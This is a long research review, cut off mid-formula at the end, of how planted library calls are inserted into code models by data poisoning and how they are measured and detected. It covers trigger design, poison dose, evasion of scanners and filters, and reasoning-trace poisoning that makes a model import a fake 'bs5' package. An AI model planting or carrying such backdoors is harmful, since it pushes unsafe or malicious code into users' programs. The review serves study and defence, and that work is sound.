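# Planted Library Calls in Code Models: How Synthetic Code Is Used to Test for Them and Detect Them

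## Planted library calls: the terms and the question

Code models are language models that write computer programs. Most programs use libraries, which are bodies of reusable code that a program imports by name and then calls, so the libraries in a code model's output determine whose code its users will run. A planted library call is one that a model makes because someone put examples into its training data to cause it. The call usually appears only in a certain context, such as files that carry a particular company's name, and the model behaves normally elsewhere. Researchers have studied planted behaviors in code models since 2020, mostly by planting them and then trying to measure or find them. It is harder to tell, when a model that somebody else trained keeps importing the same library in the same context, whether someone planted that behavior or it came from ordinary code.

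### How a model comes to write an import

Developers train a code model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to better predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the software company JetBrains, a 12-billion-weight model trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens. The share of code rose in three steps from 23% to 59%. The code came from public repositories (online project folders) and web pages, and JetBrains added several synthetic code datasets. Part of the training used a fill-in-the-middle task, where the model predicts a missing stretch of a file from the text before and after it. Code completion in an editor needs this ability because a programmer's cursor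 is rarely at the end of the file.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset. For code it commonly takes two forms, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) contrasts as learning from examples and learning from outcomes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for results, such as code that passes tests. The difference probably matters for library choice, because a model that imitates worked answers also picks up the libraries they use, while a test-based reward is the same whichever library the passing code uses.

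An import is the line of a program that makes a library available. According to the Python documentation's *The import system*, the import statement searches for a module with the given name and binds what it finds to a name the program can use. If Python can't find the module, it raises an error. The first time a module loads, Python also runs the module's code, so importing a malicious library can do damage even if the program never uses its functions. A library call, in the broad sense, is generated code that imports a named library or uses one of its functions.

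Programmers install libraries as packages, and a package's name can differ from the name a program imports. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the example of the image library Pillow, which people install as Pillow and import as PIL. The guide warns that installing a package because its name matches an import may bring in something malicious. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) reports that 54% of the imports in its models' code named third-party libraries, which need to be installed, while 41% named parts of Python's standard library and 5% could not be matched to any known package.

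### Poisoning, triggers, targets and backdoors

Data poisoning is adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the person who changed them intends. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. That definition is a little narrow for the study of planted calls, because researchers also poison data, with no victim. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure.

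A planted association links a trigger to a target. The trigger is a feature of the prompt, or of the code around it, that is meant to bring out the planted behaviour. The target is the output that should follow, which in this report is a library call. A backdoor is a planted association that leaves the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

The idea came from image recognition. Fendley and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs so that a network would misread them. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, 2020) applied the idea to deep-learning models of code. Within weeks, Schuster, Song and colleagues (*You Autocomplete Me*, 2020) had poisoned code completion tools.

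Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's definition has lasted; *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) still builds on it. They describe a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation *t* turns an input *x* into a slightly different input *t*(*x*). The target operation *r* turns the correct output *y* into the output that the attacker wants, *r*(*y*). If *F* is the trained model, the success rate is

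P[ *F*(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*) ],

the probability, over ordinary examples, that adding the trigger produces exactly the attacker's output. Others call this the attack success rate.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi experimented on models that predict a method's name from its body (a method is a named block of code). The trigger was a fragment of dead code, which never runs and so does not change what the program does. When the target was one fixed, wrong name, poisoning 1% of the training set gave success rates between 93.6% and 99.9%, and performance on clean test data stayed within about a point of the unpoisoned model's. A subtler target, the correct name with a word added in front, was much harder to plant. The researchers mention that a backdoor could steer developers towards unsafe libraries, but they did not test this.

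These terms are not fully settled. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, found that some authors count any wrong output as a successful attack, while others count only the output that the attacker chose. Only the stricter definition is useful for library calls, because a model that imports an arbitrary wrong library hasn't produced the target. Hussain and colleagues also point out that a trigger can be something already present in the input. This matters for code completion because an attacker who poisons a completion tool never sees the files that programmers later open in it, so the trigger has to be something that those programmers will write anyway.

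### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model writes a line that imports an invented library called quickledger. Someone who finds this suspicious might be making any of these claims:

- The model output the call.
- The model has learned to output the call in this context.
- Someone planted that habit.

Reading the generated code shows that the model output the call, but gives very little evidence of why. The prompt may have supplied the library, as in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), where the attack is in the rule files that a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks with tools) reads along with its task. The agent then imports a malicious package, without any change to training data. A single output may also be due to chance, because models usually pick each token with some randomness.

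If the model has learned the habit, then it makes the call more often when the context is present than when it is absent, and training caused this difference. Showing the difference requires comparing many prompts with and without the context, and the context can't simply be an instruction to use the library.

To say that a library call was planted is to claim that someone deliberately changed the training data, and the model's behaviour may not reveal this. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument with images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and the resulting model leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes a classifier towards the label "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data. The hat and the ball are both features that predict a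 label, and Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

A hypothetical equivalent for libraries is a freight company that wrote quickledger for its own accounts and publishes its code. Every file has the company's name at the top, and nearly all of them import quickledger. A model trained on those files would properly learn to import quickledger in files that carry the company's name. An attacker who wanted the same behaviour would produce training files that look much the same.

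This does happen in code models, though the best evidence so far isn't about libraries. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched normally trained models for trigger-like features across 44 combinations of model, task and target, and found them widespread. They attribute these features partly to skewed datasets, in which an identifier happens to appear often with a particular answer. The associations had weaker effects than deliberately injected ones. Chen and colleagues call them natural backdoors, but they aren't backdoors under the definition above, because nobody planted them.

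### The trigger gap

The learned habit is the claim that one can measure directly from a model's outputs. The measure is the trigger gap:

trigger gap = P(target | trigger) − P(target | matched prompt).

A matched prompt contains the same coding request as a triggered prompt but lacks the trigger. The gap is the rate of the library call on triggered prompts minus its rate on matched prompts.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 requests for a function that reads invoices, each in a file that opens with the freight company's name. The model imports quickledger in 82 of them. The tester repeats the requests with another company's name in the same place and gets 4 imports, so the gap is 0.82 − 0.04 = 0.78. A different model might import quickledger 82 times with the freight company's name and 79 times without it, for a gap of 0.03, which chance could easily produce with so few prompts. Both models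 would have an attack success rate of 82%, but the second usually uses quickledger for invoices, whichever company is named. Models do have ordinary preferences of this kind, which *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) attributes partly to how common each library is in open-source code.

The early experiments mostly didn't need the subtraction. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi picked their fixed target name at random, and a model would presumably almost never give that name to an arbitrary method, so the success rate and the gap are nearly equal. The two can differ greatly when the target is a popular library.

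The gap alone can't show that a call was planted, because a model trained only on the freight company's honest code might also score 0.78. An experimenter can test whether planting caused the gap by using a control model, a comparable model trained without the planted examples. If the gap is 0.78 in the poisoned model and close to zero in the control, the planted examples caused it. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model usually has no such control.

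### Where the library sits in the association

A library can be part of the trigger, or it can be the target, or both.

A library is part of the trigger when the file already imports it. Schuster and colleagues used imports to aim an attack at a single project. Many repositories import their own modules in nearly every file, and those lines are rare elsewhere, so they identify the project well. The planted behaviour was suggesting an insecure setting for an encryption library. In one attack, poisoning raised the chance that a completion tool would suggest the insecure setting first from 0% to 73% in the targeted repository. The tool almost never suggested it first in other repositories.

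A library is the target when the model adds it. In the freight example, the file opens with only the company's name, and the model adds the import of quickledger.

Testing is harder when the same library is both trigger and target, for example when the trigger is a file's import of the library and the target is a call to one particular function in it. Any competent model is more likely to call a library that the file has imported, so comparing files with and without the import would show a large gap even in a clean model. Most of that gap would reflect ordinary programming. Comparing the model with a control model on the same files is more informative.

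### Who plants associations, and why they use synthetic code

Attackers plant associations to get harmful code into other people's programs, and they need the planting to go unnoticed. Dataset owners sometimes plant a harmless association as a watermark, so they can later show that a model was trained on their data. Researchers plant associations to learn how easily models pick them up and whether detectors find them. The mechanism is much the same in all three cases, so a tester can't tell from a large trigger gap which group planted the association, or whether anyone did.

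Researchers who plant a pattern in a model know what they planted, unlike people who examine the model from outside. Synthetic code, written for the purpose by a program or another model, increases this advantage because researchers know which patterns it is supposed to contain. *Poison with Style* (2026), for example, used a code model to generate scripts with five chosen types of security weakness, then ran automated checks for syntax errors and undefined variables. Code collected from the internet may already contain the same patterns in unknown amounts.

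It also lets the experimenter vary the dose (the number or share of planted examples) while keeping everything else fixed. When Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi doubled the poisoned share from 5% to 10% for their harder target, the success rate rose from 29.2% to 69.8% on one Java model but stayed at about 18% on the corresponding Python model.

Library calls are convenient here because scoring is nearly mechanical. The experimenter only has to check whether a given library name appears among the imports, while deciding whether code is insecure can require judgement. An experimenter can even invent a library, so that ordinary code contains no examples of it and a model without the planted behaviour should import it at a rate close to zero. A control model is still worth checking, because models often import things that don't exist.

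Exact matching still needs care. The scorer has to look for the import name, because a search for Pillow would miss every program that imports PIL. Python programs can also load a module through a function instead of an import statement, which a simple text search may overlook. An import is also a weaker result than a working call, so *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* reports two rates, one for tasks where the generated code imports the malicious package and one for tasks where the code also runs successfully and invokes the package.

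## Training data that ties a trigger to a library call

In most experiments on planted calls, researchers take real code, change one call in some of the files, mix those files into a much larger set of ordinary code, and fine-tune a model on the mixture. They then give the model unfinished files it hasn't seen and count how often it writes the changed call. Several papers use the same test case, a web page built with Flask.

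### The web-page example

Flask is a Python library for building websites. A Flask program usually produces a page by calling render_template, which fills gaps in an HTML file with data, such as a visitor's username. If a visitor has typed HTML code in place of a username, render_template by default escapes that code, which means making it harmless.

Flask uses another library, jinja2, to fill in the template, which a program can also call directly. The direct call, jinja2.Template().render(), leaves escaping off by default, so an attacker could get a script into the page and steal other visitors' cookies. This weakness is known as cross-site scripting.

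An unpoisoned model normally suggests render_template. The planted behaviour is to suggest the direct jinja2 call instead, which replaces a call to one well-known library with a call to another.

### Building the test set

The first step is to choose a context and collect files that contain it. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues gathered 614,901 Python files from 18,310 public repositories and divided them into three parts, keeping each repository's files together. In one part they found 1,345 files that call render_template. They set 40 of these aside for testing and made the poisoned examples from others. They used the second part as ordinary code for fine-tuning and the third to test whether poisoning had worsened the model's general performance.

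In the simplest design, each poisoned training example is a copy of a real file with the jinja2 call in place of render_template. The trigger is then any Flask function that is about to produce a page.

Tying the call to a narrower trigger, such as a company's name, requires a second kind of example. Schuster and colleagues used "bad" examples, which contain the name and the unsafe call, and "good" examples, which contain the safe call without the name. If the data held only bad examples, the model could fit them by making the unsafe call everywhere. Adding the good examples makes the name useful for predicting which call appears. Schuster and colleagues also added examples that use the module's other functions, so that the model would stay accurate on them.

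TROJANPUZZLE used only 160 poisoned files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000 (0.2%). Aghakhani and colleagues started from 10 real files and made 16 copies of each, so the 160 files were not independent examples. They fine-tuned a 350-million-weight version of CodeGen, an openly released code model, for up to three epochs (passes through the training data).

To test the model, the researchers cut off each of the 40 reserved files just before the render_template call and had it continue each file 50 times. A continuation counted only if it contained the planted call, not just any unsafe code. Their main measure, attack@10, is the share of files for which at least one of the first ten continuations contains the planted call.

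This test has no matched prompts because the trigger is the context itself, and code that isn't about to render a page needs neither call. Aghakhani and colleagues instead compared the poisoned model with the model they started from, which never produced the jinja2 call on these prompts. A model fine-tuned on 80,000 clean files would have been a better control, since ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's output, but the choice of control probably didn't matter much for a call this rare.

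### The early results

Schuster and colleagues planted simpler targets than the web-page call: the insecure encryption setting, an outdated version of a security protocol, and a setting that makes encryption passwords easier to guess. They attacked Pythia, an early code completion system, and a model based on GPT-2. Across many attacks that fine-tuned the model directly on poisoned files, its confidence in the planted option almost always rose from 0–20% to 30–100%. An attack aimed at all repositories raised the insecure encryption setting's chance of being the top suggestion from 0% to 100%.

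They also checked by hand whether the targeted models had learned the name that identified a repository or only the lines it had appeared in. When they added a new file containing the name in different lines, the models still suggested the insecure option, so the association had carried over to code outside the poisoning set.

Aghakhani and colleagues moved to longer targets, including the whole jinja2 call. They tested four weaknesses, and with the simplest design the average attack@10 was 41.88%. The web-page case was the hardest. They attribute this to the rarity of the direct jinja2 call, which appeared only 7 times in the 18,310 repositories, while the targets of the two easiest cases appeared 504 and 87 times. If they are right, it's easier to make a model favour a call that is already common in its training data than one that is rare.

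More training didn't strengthen the association. In one of the easier cases, where the unsafe call lets a visitor fetch files outside the intended folder, attack@10 fell from 72.5% after two epochs to 45% after ten.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the web-page experiment with their attack, CodeBreaker, and added the missing comparison. They again used 40 test files, but gave the model each file both with and without an added trigger and took ten completions each time, for a total of 400 completions with the trigger and 400 without. They tried three triggers: an English comment, an import unrelated to web pages, and the import line that Flask programmers normally write. The following counts of unsafe completions are for the simplest design, which Aghakhani and colleagues had also used.

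| Trigger | Epochs | With trigger (of 400) | Without trigger (of 400) | Trigger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English comment | 1 | 154 | 3 | 0.38 |
| English comment | 3 | 154 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated import | 1 | 149 | 78 | 0.18 |
| Unrelated import | 3 | 161 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Usual Flask import | 1 | 174 | 31 | 0.36 |
| Usual Flask import | 3 | 170 | 10 | 0.40 |

The gaps are approximate, because Yan and colleagues ran each test at three levels of randomness and reported the highest rate.

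After one epoch, the comment and the unrelated import had similar attack success rates (154 and 149 completions). But the model often made the unsafe call without the import too, so the gap between completions with and without the trigger was less than half as large for the import as for the comment. Two more epochs mostly removed this difference between the triggers, so the model seems to have learned the unsafe call first and later learned to make it only when the trigger was present.

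Yan and colleagues attribute the leakage to import lines looking like normal code, which makes them harder for the model to recognise as triggers. The Flask import may have leaked for a simpler reason. Aghakhani and colleagues found a similar import in 98% of the files that call render_template, so many of the supposedly clean prompts probably already contained something very close to the trigger. That can't explain the leakage from the unrelated import, which leaked more.

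CodeBreaker's contribution was to rewrite the unsafe call so that automated checkers don't recognise it. After one epoch, the three rewritten versions appeared in 118 to 185 of 400 completions when the trigger comment was present, and in one or two when it was absent. Yan and colleagues read 10,800 completions by hand to see whether the planted code would run. At least 97% of the planted code was fully functional for two of the versions, and 84.6% for the most heavily rewritten one.

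### A target that no poisoned file contains

In the experiments so far, the model could have memorised the target as a fixed string. TROJANPUZZLE is named after a design that tests whether a model can learn a target that never appears in full in the poisoned files.

The word "render" occurs twice in the web-page case, once in the usual Flask import near the top of the file and once in the unsafe jinja2 call. In each poisoned copy, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced both occurrences with the same random word, for example "home" in one copy and "family" in another. No poisoned file contains the unsafe call itself, but they all follow the rule that the word in the import also goes into the call. A real Flask file has "render" in its import, so a model that has learned the rule will complete the unsafe call.

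Hiding the word roughly halved the average attack@10 over the four weaknesses, to 20.42% from 41.25% for an otherwise similar design that left the word in place. Both designs put the example code in docstrings, which are blocks of explanatory text that Python doesn't execute. The design with the visible word scored almost the same as one with the examples in live code (41.88%), so models evidently learn to write calls from code that appears only as text.

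The starting model had probably seen the complete unsafe calls in its earlier training, so the 20.42% may partly reflect recall rather than rule learning. To separate the two explanations, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, put a random word into the trigger and checked whether the poisoned model copied it into the call, producing a call that nobody would have written before. In the file-fetching case, between 62% and 76% of completions did this, depending on the size of the model, and almost none did without the trigger, so the models had learned to copy the word from the trigger.

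A poisoned model may have learned a procedure for constructing the target call from the prompt, in which case a search of the training data for the finished call could find nothing.

### Targets that vary with the prompt

Rubel and colleagues generalized this idea by describing an attack as a trigger pattern and a mapping *M*, which takes one token in the trigger and returns one token in the target. The attack by Schuster and colleagues has no mapping, only a fixed target. TROJANPUZZLE uses the simplest mapping, *M*(*t*) = *t*, which copies the token unchanged.

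Other mappings are possible if the model can learn them. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The mapping used by Rubel and colleagues adds a fixed list of numbers *d* to the trigger token's embedding and picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the result. The trigger and the target then needn't share a word, and any phrase that a group of programmers habitually writes could be the trigger; Rubel and colleagues chose a licence notice.

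They tested each model on up to 120 unfinished files, with and without the notice, and took ten completions of each. In the file-fetching case, the unsafe call appeared in 64% to 77% of completions with the notice and 6% to 7% without it. The web-page case almost completely failed, with the unsafe jinja2 call appearing in at most 1% of completions, with or without the notice, on models of 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion weights. Poisoned files made up 2% of the training data, ten times the share Yan and colleagues used. Like Aghakhani and colleagues, Rubel and colleagues attribute this failure to the target being rare code for a common task. The difficulty of the mapping must also matter, because the simpler design had worked on nearly the same call.

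In Rubel and colleagues' most flexible design, the trigger contains numbers that point to words further down in the prompt, and the model should suggest the word at that position, so the target can be different in every file. With 10% of the training data poisoned and three to five words to choose from, the two larger models gave the right word in 93% and 87% of completions. With ten to fifteen words, all three models fell below 10%. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the attack has no practical use on models this small, but suspect that it might work on larger ones.

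A tester looking for one fixed target would miss such an association, because no single library name would appear unusually often. The tester has to work out the expected answer for each prompt.

### Coding style as the trigger

The triggers described so far are specific pieces of text in a file. *Poison with Style* instead uses the formatting style of the whole file as the trigger, choosing the style produced by Yapf, an automatic formatter. Many programmers run their code through such formatters, which rearrange spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules without changing what the program does. A programmer who uses Yapf would set off the trigger in every file without typing anything unusual.

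The training data paired unsafe examples in the trigger style with closely matched safe examples without that style. It also paired examples that started out safe with unsafe counterparts in the trigger style. The final set contained equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples. Before it was trained on this set, the model was fine-tuned on ordinary scripts in five popular styles to teach it to tell the styles apart. Leaving out this first stage mostly lowered the success rate on real scripts and raised the rate of unsafe code when the trigger was absent.

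They tested cross-site scripting as one of five weaknesses, using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. This test is broader than the render_template example because it counted any completed program that the security scanner CodeQL flagged as vulnerable, whichever call was responsible. On real scripts suited to this weakness, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 95.2% of prompts in the trigger style and 9.5% of unformatted prompts. The original model's rates were 0.3% and 1.2%. The trigger gap was about 0.86 in the poisoned model and about −0.01 in the original.

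This comparison is the most complete in the group because it tests both the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one on prompts with and without the trigger. The results depend heavily on the test. On model-generated scripts, the unpoisoned model already produced vulnerable code for 15.6% of trigger prompts and 20.9% of the others. The attack's success also varied by weakness. For database queries that an attacker can tamper with, the success rate was only 35.3% on suitable real scripts and 1.0% on a general collection.

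A fixed phrase worked as well as style for cross-site scripting on the suitable real scripts (95.2% with the phrase, 10.0% without), but style usually worked better for the other weaknesses.

The researchers in this study trained the model themselves and imagined an attacker publishing it for others to download. Such an attacker has much more control than one who can only add files to someone else's data. They poisoned half of the 32,706 training examples for cross-site scripting, so the high success rates are weak evidence of what a few hundred files in a large public dataset could do.

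### How many examples it takes

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Larger datasets protect a model if an attack's success depends on that percentage, because the attacker would need to poison more files, but they offer little protection if it depends on the number of poisoned examples.

TROJANPUZZLE offers an early hint that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned files rather than their share of the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files, which halved the poisoned share to 0.1%. The average attack@10 fell from 41.88% to 36.25% for the simplest design and stayed at about 20% for the design with the hidden word. In the file-fetching case, they increased the set to 240,000 files and saw no significant difference.

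The largest study of this question is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

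Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than the amount of training data, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. The outcome still depended on the number of poisoned documents. They found the same pattern for two other behaviours: switching from English to German, planted by further training an existing model, and complying with harmful requests, planted during fine-tuning.

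None of these behaviours is a library call, and the difference could matter. Gibberish and German are easy to tell apart from normal output, and a model can produce either after almost any prompt. An unsafe jinja2 call has to appear at one particular point in a program, in place of a call the model strongly prefers. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many files it would take to plant a library call during pre-training. The more general finding, that the required number grows much more slowly than the dataset, may well still apply.

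Evidence from code models is more mixed. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that describe in English what a piece of code does. The trigger was a line added to the code, and the target was a fixed false description. They report that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor, but the effect was weak. With a dataset of this size, three kinds of trigger tested on two models had success rates of 14.1%, 2.94%, 2.16%, 0.16%, 0.02% and zero. Even 2% is a real effect, because a clean model would almost never produce the target sentence by chance, but most code containing the trigger would still have received a normal description.

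The same 20 poisoned examples worked far better in smaller datasets. With 100,000 to 300,000 training examples, a fixed trigger succeeded more than 70% of the time on one model and more than 60% on another, though a third model never learned the association in this range. But the percentage of poisoned examples alone doesn't predict the result. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack failed with a dataset of 10,000 examples, which contains one poisoned example, and worked with a dataset of 200,000, which contains 20.

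A threshold effect could explain some of the apparent conflict between these results. In a training set of 10,000, most of Wang and colleagues' attacks went from complete failure to over 80% success as the number of poisoned examples rose from three to nine. Souly and colleagues also saw a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Near such a threshold, a moderate amount of extra clean data could make an attack fail, while well above it the same amount might have little effect.

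The number of poisoned examples needed can depend on the training procedure, so twenty may be enough under one training schedule and far too few under another. Models update their weights after each batch of examples, and Wang and colleagues mostly used batches of one, so each poisoned example got its own update. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80% with batches of one to under 5% with batches of 32. Souly and colleagues also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

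A small dose of poisoned data can also have an effect that the trigger gap doesn't show. Rubel and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the data in the file-fetching case, copying a word from the trigger into the target as in TROJANPUZZLE. The model then made the unsafe call in 12% of completions without the trigger and 13% with it, compared with 5% and 3% for a control model fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned examples seem to have made the unsafe call more common without tying it to the trigger. At a dose of 1%, the association appeared, and the model made the call in 7% of completions without the trigger and 64% with it.

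### What this means for scoring

Apart from gibberish and false descriptions, the targets in these experiments are mostly unsafe uses of well-known libraries, so few of them would show up in a list of a program's imports. In the file-fetching case, the safe call (send_from_directory) and the unsafe one (send_file) both belong to Flask, so a scorer that checked only import names would find no difference between a clean model and a thoroughly poisoned one. The web-page case switches from Flask to jinja2, but programs also import jinja2 for legitimate reasons. The scorer therefore has to find the call itself and check how the program uses it.

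Clean models also make these calls. In TROJANPUZZLE, the CodeGen model used the unsafe file-fetching call at least once in ten attempts on 12.5% of the test files before any poisoning. A poisoned model's success rate therefore includes some unsafe calls that the poisoning didn't cause.

The number of attempts per prompt also makes a large difference. In the web-page test by Yan and colleagues, 38.5% of completions after the English comment contained the unsafe call, but 55% of the files had at least one such completion among their ten. The second figure matters to an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it rises with every additional attempt, even for clean models. Attack@10 figures from one paper therefore can't be compared with per-completion rates from another.

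Scoring with a security scanner, as in *Poison with Style*, catches unsafe code in forms that the experimenter didn't foresee. It also counts weaknesses unrelated to the planted examples and misses any that the scanner has no rule for. A scanner is little help when the planted library is just unfamiliar or belongs to a favoured company, because the code may be safe. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over its rivals', and it's unclear how code analysis would catch that.

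The success rates for unsafe calls also don't transfer directly to unfamiliar library names. The repeated trouble with the jinja2 call suggests that rare targets are harder to plant, and a library that doesn't exist is the rarest possible target. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that triggers containing uncommon words tended to work better and went off by accident less often. An invented library name may therefore work well as a trigger but be hard to plant as a target.

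## When a model's behaviour does not mirror its training code

Most of the experiments described so far tested a model on the same kind of file that the poisoned examples came from. A model trained on altered Flask pages, for example, had to complete other Flask pages. But models have also imported a planted library in a kind of task that none of the altered examples contained. They have also memorised a library without being able to answer simple questions about it, so the code a model writes may not show everything it has learned about a library.

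### An import carried over from other tasks

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often teach this by fine-tuning on worked examples, called reasoning traces, and many download these from public collections. One collection, OpenThoughts-114k, had about 76,000 downloads a month at the time of *Thought-Transfer*. In that paper, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could change a model's answers on one task by altering only the reasoning in examples of other tasks.

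In their code test, the planted behaviour was to import the Python library Beautiful Soup from "bs5" instead of its actual import name, bs4. Python programmers often use this library for web scraping, which means extracting information from web pages. An attacker could publish a malicious package under the unverified name "bs5".

The training set consisted of 20,000 programming examples from OpenThoughts. Chaudhari and colleagues randomly picked 200 covering many kinds of programming task, but not web scraping. They had a language model write reasoning that used bs5 to handle web-scraping requests, then blend it into the reasoning of the 200 examples. They left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly released model, and gave it 100 web-scraping requests. It imported bs5 in 98% of its answers.

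The name bs5 was in the training data, and so was some reasoning about web scraping. But none of the 200 altered examples asked for a web scraper, and the attacker had not changed any of their answers to import bs5. The reasoning traces mentioned the import only briefly, yet the model used it in working code for a different task. This resembles the way models learned to write calls from docstrings. A check of only the final answers in this dataset would have found nothing wrong, but a text search of the traces for "bs5" would have found the name immediately.

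### What the 98% leaves open

The 98% is an attack success rate, and calculating a trigger gap requires a second rate to compare it with. Chaudhari and colleagues give no bs5 rate for the original model, for a model trained on the unaltered examples, or for the poisoned model on other coding tasks. Their appendix adds only two sample answers, both to web-scraping requests.

The lack of an unpoisoned comparison probably doesn't matter much, because an unpoisoned model would presumably write bs5 very rarely.

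The missing rate on other coding tasks is a bigger problem. The altered traces mention bs5 in the middle of unrelated programming problems, so the model might also have learned to import it in unrelated programs, and the 98% figure doesn't rule this out. If it did, the behaviour wouldn't be tied to web scraping and so wouldn't be a backdoor in the sense used here.

It is also unclear what the model learned. In one sample answer, the model's reasoning mentions bs4 and then describes bs5 as the latest version. A model that had learned this as a fact would write bs5 wherever it would otherwise have written bs4, including in web scraping, the main use of Beautiful Soup. That would help explain why the behaviour carried over from one task to another. A useful test would be to ask the model to tidy up an HTML file already on the user's computer, which involves no scraping.

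### Other targets and two filters

Chaudhari and colleagues planted four other behaviours, using altered traces from organic chemistry problems.

| Planted behaviour | Altered examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Import bs5 when scraping web pages | 200 of 20,000, mixed programming tasks | 98% |
| Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | 10 of 1,000, chemistry | 79% |
| Recommend a particular VPN (a service that encrypts internet traffic) | 10 of 1,000, chemistry | 69% |
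| Treat only benzene-like molecules as aromatic | 10 of 1,000, chemistry | 43% |
| Overstate how anonymous a VPN makes its users | 10 of 1,000, chemistry | 22% |

The original model showed none of the four chemistry-trained behaviours on the test questions. For the textbook and the benzene error, Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the poisoned model on questions about other topics, and it never showed the planted behaviour. These results are therefore better controlled than the bs5 result, although the success rates are lower.

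They attribute the high bs5 rate to the distinctive import, the predictable syntax of code and the spread of altered examples over many tasks. A simpler possible explanation is the number of altered examples. Their share was 1% in every case, but the code test had twenty times as many of them, and the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

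The bs5 result suggests that rare targets are not always hard to plant, since an import of bs5 must be even rarer than the direct jinja2 call. The bs5 import may have been easier to plant because it differs from an extremely common import by a single character.

Altering only the reasoning doesn't always work this well. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an earlier attack that also left questions and answers clean. Chaudhari and colleagues reported that it had a success rate of only 5% to 15% when the trigger was a topic.

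Later training on clean data may not remove the planted behaviour. One poisoned model showed it on 81% of requests, and on 80% after three more epochs of fine-tuning on clean examples. A developer might also have little reason to be suspicious, because the poisoned datasets raised the model's scores on mathematics and science benchmarks by roughly 10 to 15 points. These gains are relative to the original model, so they probably came from the reasoning examples in general and not from the poisoning.

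Two filters did poorly at finding the altered traces. The first measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A threshold that removed 15% of the altered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than removing traces at random. The second used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace for logical consistency. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 4% of the altered traces. At 14%, it caught 18% of those with the attacker's reasoning blended in and 41% of those with it added at the end.

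All the altered traces in the filter tests came from chemistry examples, so there is no filter result for bs5. It could be harder to filter than the VPN asides, because an aside about web scraping is less out of place in a programming problem than one about VPNs in a chemistry problem, and the consistency scores were less useful when the two subjects were related. But a filter for code can compare every imported name with a list of known packages, which might make bs5 easier to catch than the VPN in these tests, a real and well-known product.

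### A response that appears nowhere in the corpus

A text search would find bs5 because the altered traces contain the name. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted responses that a search for their complete text would miss. They call this method indirect data poisoning and designed it as a dataset watermark.

The secret was a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The obvious way to plant it would be to put the prompt and response into the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues instead used the fact that each training example pushes a model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. They worked out the gradient *g* that the secret would produce, then searched for other texts whose gradients *g*₁, *g*₂, … add up to a push in nearly the same direction. In other words, they looked for texts that maximise

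cos( *g*, *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … ),

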